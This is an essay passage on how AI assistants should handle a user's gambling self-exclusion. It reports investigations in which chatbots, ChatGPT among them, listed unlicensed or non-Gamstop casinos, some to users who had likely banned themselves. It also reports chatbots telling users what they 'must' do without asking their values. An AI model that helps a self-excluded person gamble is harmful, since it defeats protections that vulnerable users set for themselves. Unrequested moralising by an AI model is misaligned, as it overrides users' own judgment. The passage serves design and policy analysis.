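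In March 2026, Investigate Europe's *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* reported on a test of seven chatbots in ten countries. Some answers undermined self-exclusion schemes. In Britain, ChatGPT listed casinos outside Gamstop, with a warning. Someone who asks for such a list may well have banned herself, since other gamblers have little reason to care whether a casino is in the scheme. ChatGPT therefore had evidence that the user had earlier asked to be kept from gambling, but it helped her find a casino anyway.

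eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* relays replies from Google and OpenAI that The Guardian reported. Google said it designed Gemini to give helpful information and point out risks where appropriate. OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests that facilitate harmful behaviour and to offer lawful alternatives. Google's aim leaves more of the decision to the user than OpenAI's does.

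Unlicensed casinos were still a problem in October 2026. *Dutch Study Finds All 10 AI Assistants Named Unlicensed Casinos* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the organisation behind a Dutch quality mark for gambling affiliates asked ten AI assistants nine questions. All ten named at least one casino without a Dutch licence, and three described such casinos as legal. The study didn't test how chatbots respond to someone who mentions a gambling problem, but it matters for self-exclusion because national schemes don't cover unlicensed sites.

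A better test would vary how long ago the person mentioned the problem and how many betting questions came in between. *Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?* includes nine prompts based on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, and the test could reuse their wording.

### Four ways to handle the conflict

Suppose Anna has an AI assistant that knows about her ban, and in week three she asks it to find her somewhere to bet. A rule to follow her instructions doesn't settle what the assistant should do, because she has given two that conflict. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that models should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. The word "ordinarily" allows for exceptions, but it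 doesn't settle whether Anna's case is one.

The assistant could follow the ban by refusing until it ends. *SwitchTube* (2026) uses the term "commitment interface" for tools that hold a person's future self to her present goal, such as a browser extension that locks her out of Facebook after 30 minutes. It cites research showing that these tools generally reduce screen time more when they are stricter. But a strict tool would hold Anna just as firmly to a request she made in a temper or under pressure from her partner. If she changed her mind after careful thought, the assistant would work against her for months. The designer also has to decide how far the ban extends, and refusing to discuss football scores would probably be too far.

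An assistant that **follows the latest choice** is easy to build and treats Anna as an adult, but it makes her ban useless at the only time she needs it. If the assistant learns from her record, finding her a site where she then bets will also make it more likely to help next time.

**Weighing both by context** is the most flexible option. The assistant could consider the time of night, Anna's recent losses and how long she has wanted to bet again. But this depends on a model of Anna that may be wrong, and Jeon and colleagues warn that learning from people with a wrong model of them can do more harm than good. The designer's values can also override Anna's. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, describes chatbots that told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, substance use and gaming without asking what they cared about. Many users accepted the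 verdicts.

Weighing by context also makes the ban less binding. If the assistant lets Anna bet whenever she seems calm and has a good reason, she can learn to sound calm and give one. The ban is then a soft commitment, because she can talk her way out of it.

When Anna registers, the assistant could ask what it should do if she later wants to bet. Her answer would be what Davis calls a resolution preference, so the assistant wouldn't have to guess. But if she answers just after a heavy loss, her answer may be as impulsive as the ban. The wording of the question could also sway her, just as suggested amounts swayed bet365 customers who were setting deposit limits. Naive gamblers would see little point in the question.

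Anna may also want to change her answer in week three. The assistant could make her wait before a new answer takes effect, as the law does for deposit limits, so that a change of mind lasting one evening would have no effect. But somebody has to choose how long she waits. Anna may pick a year if she chooses on the night of her loss, while the betting company may pick an hour.
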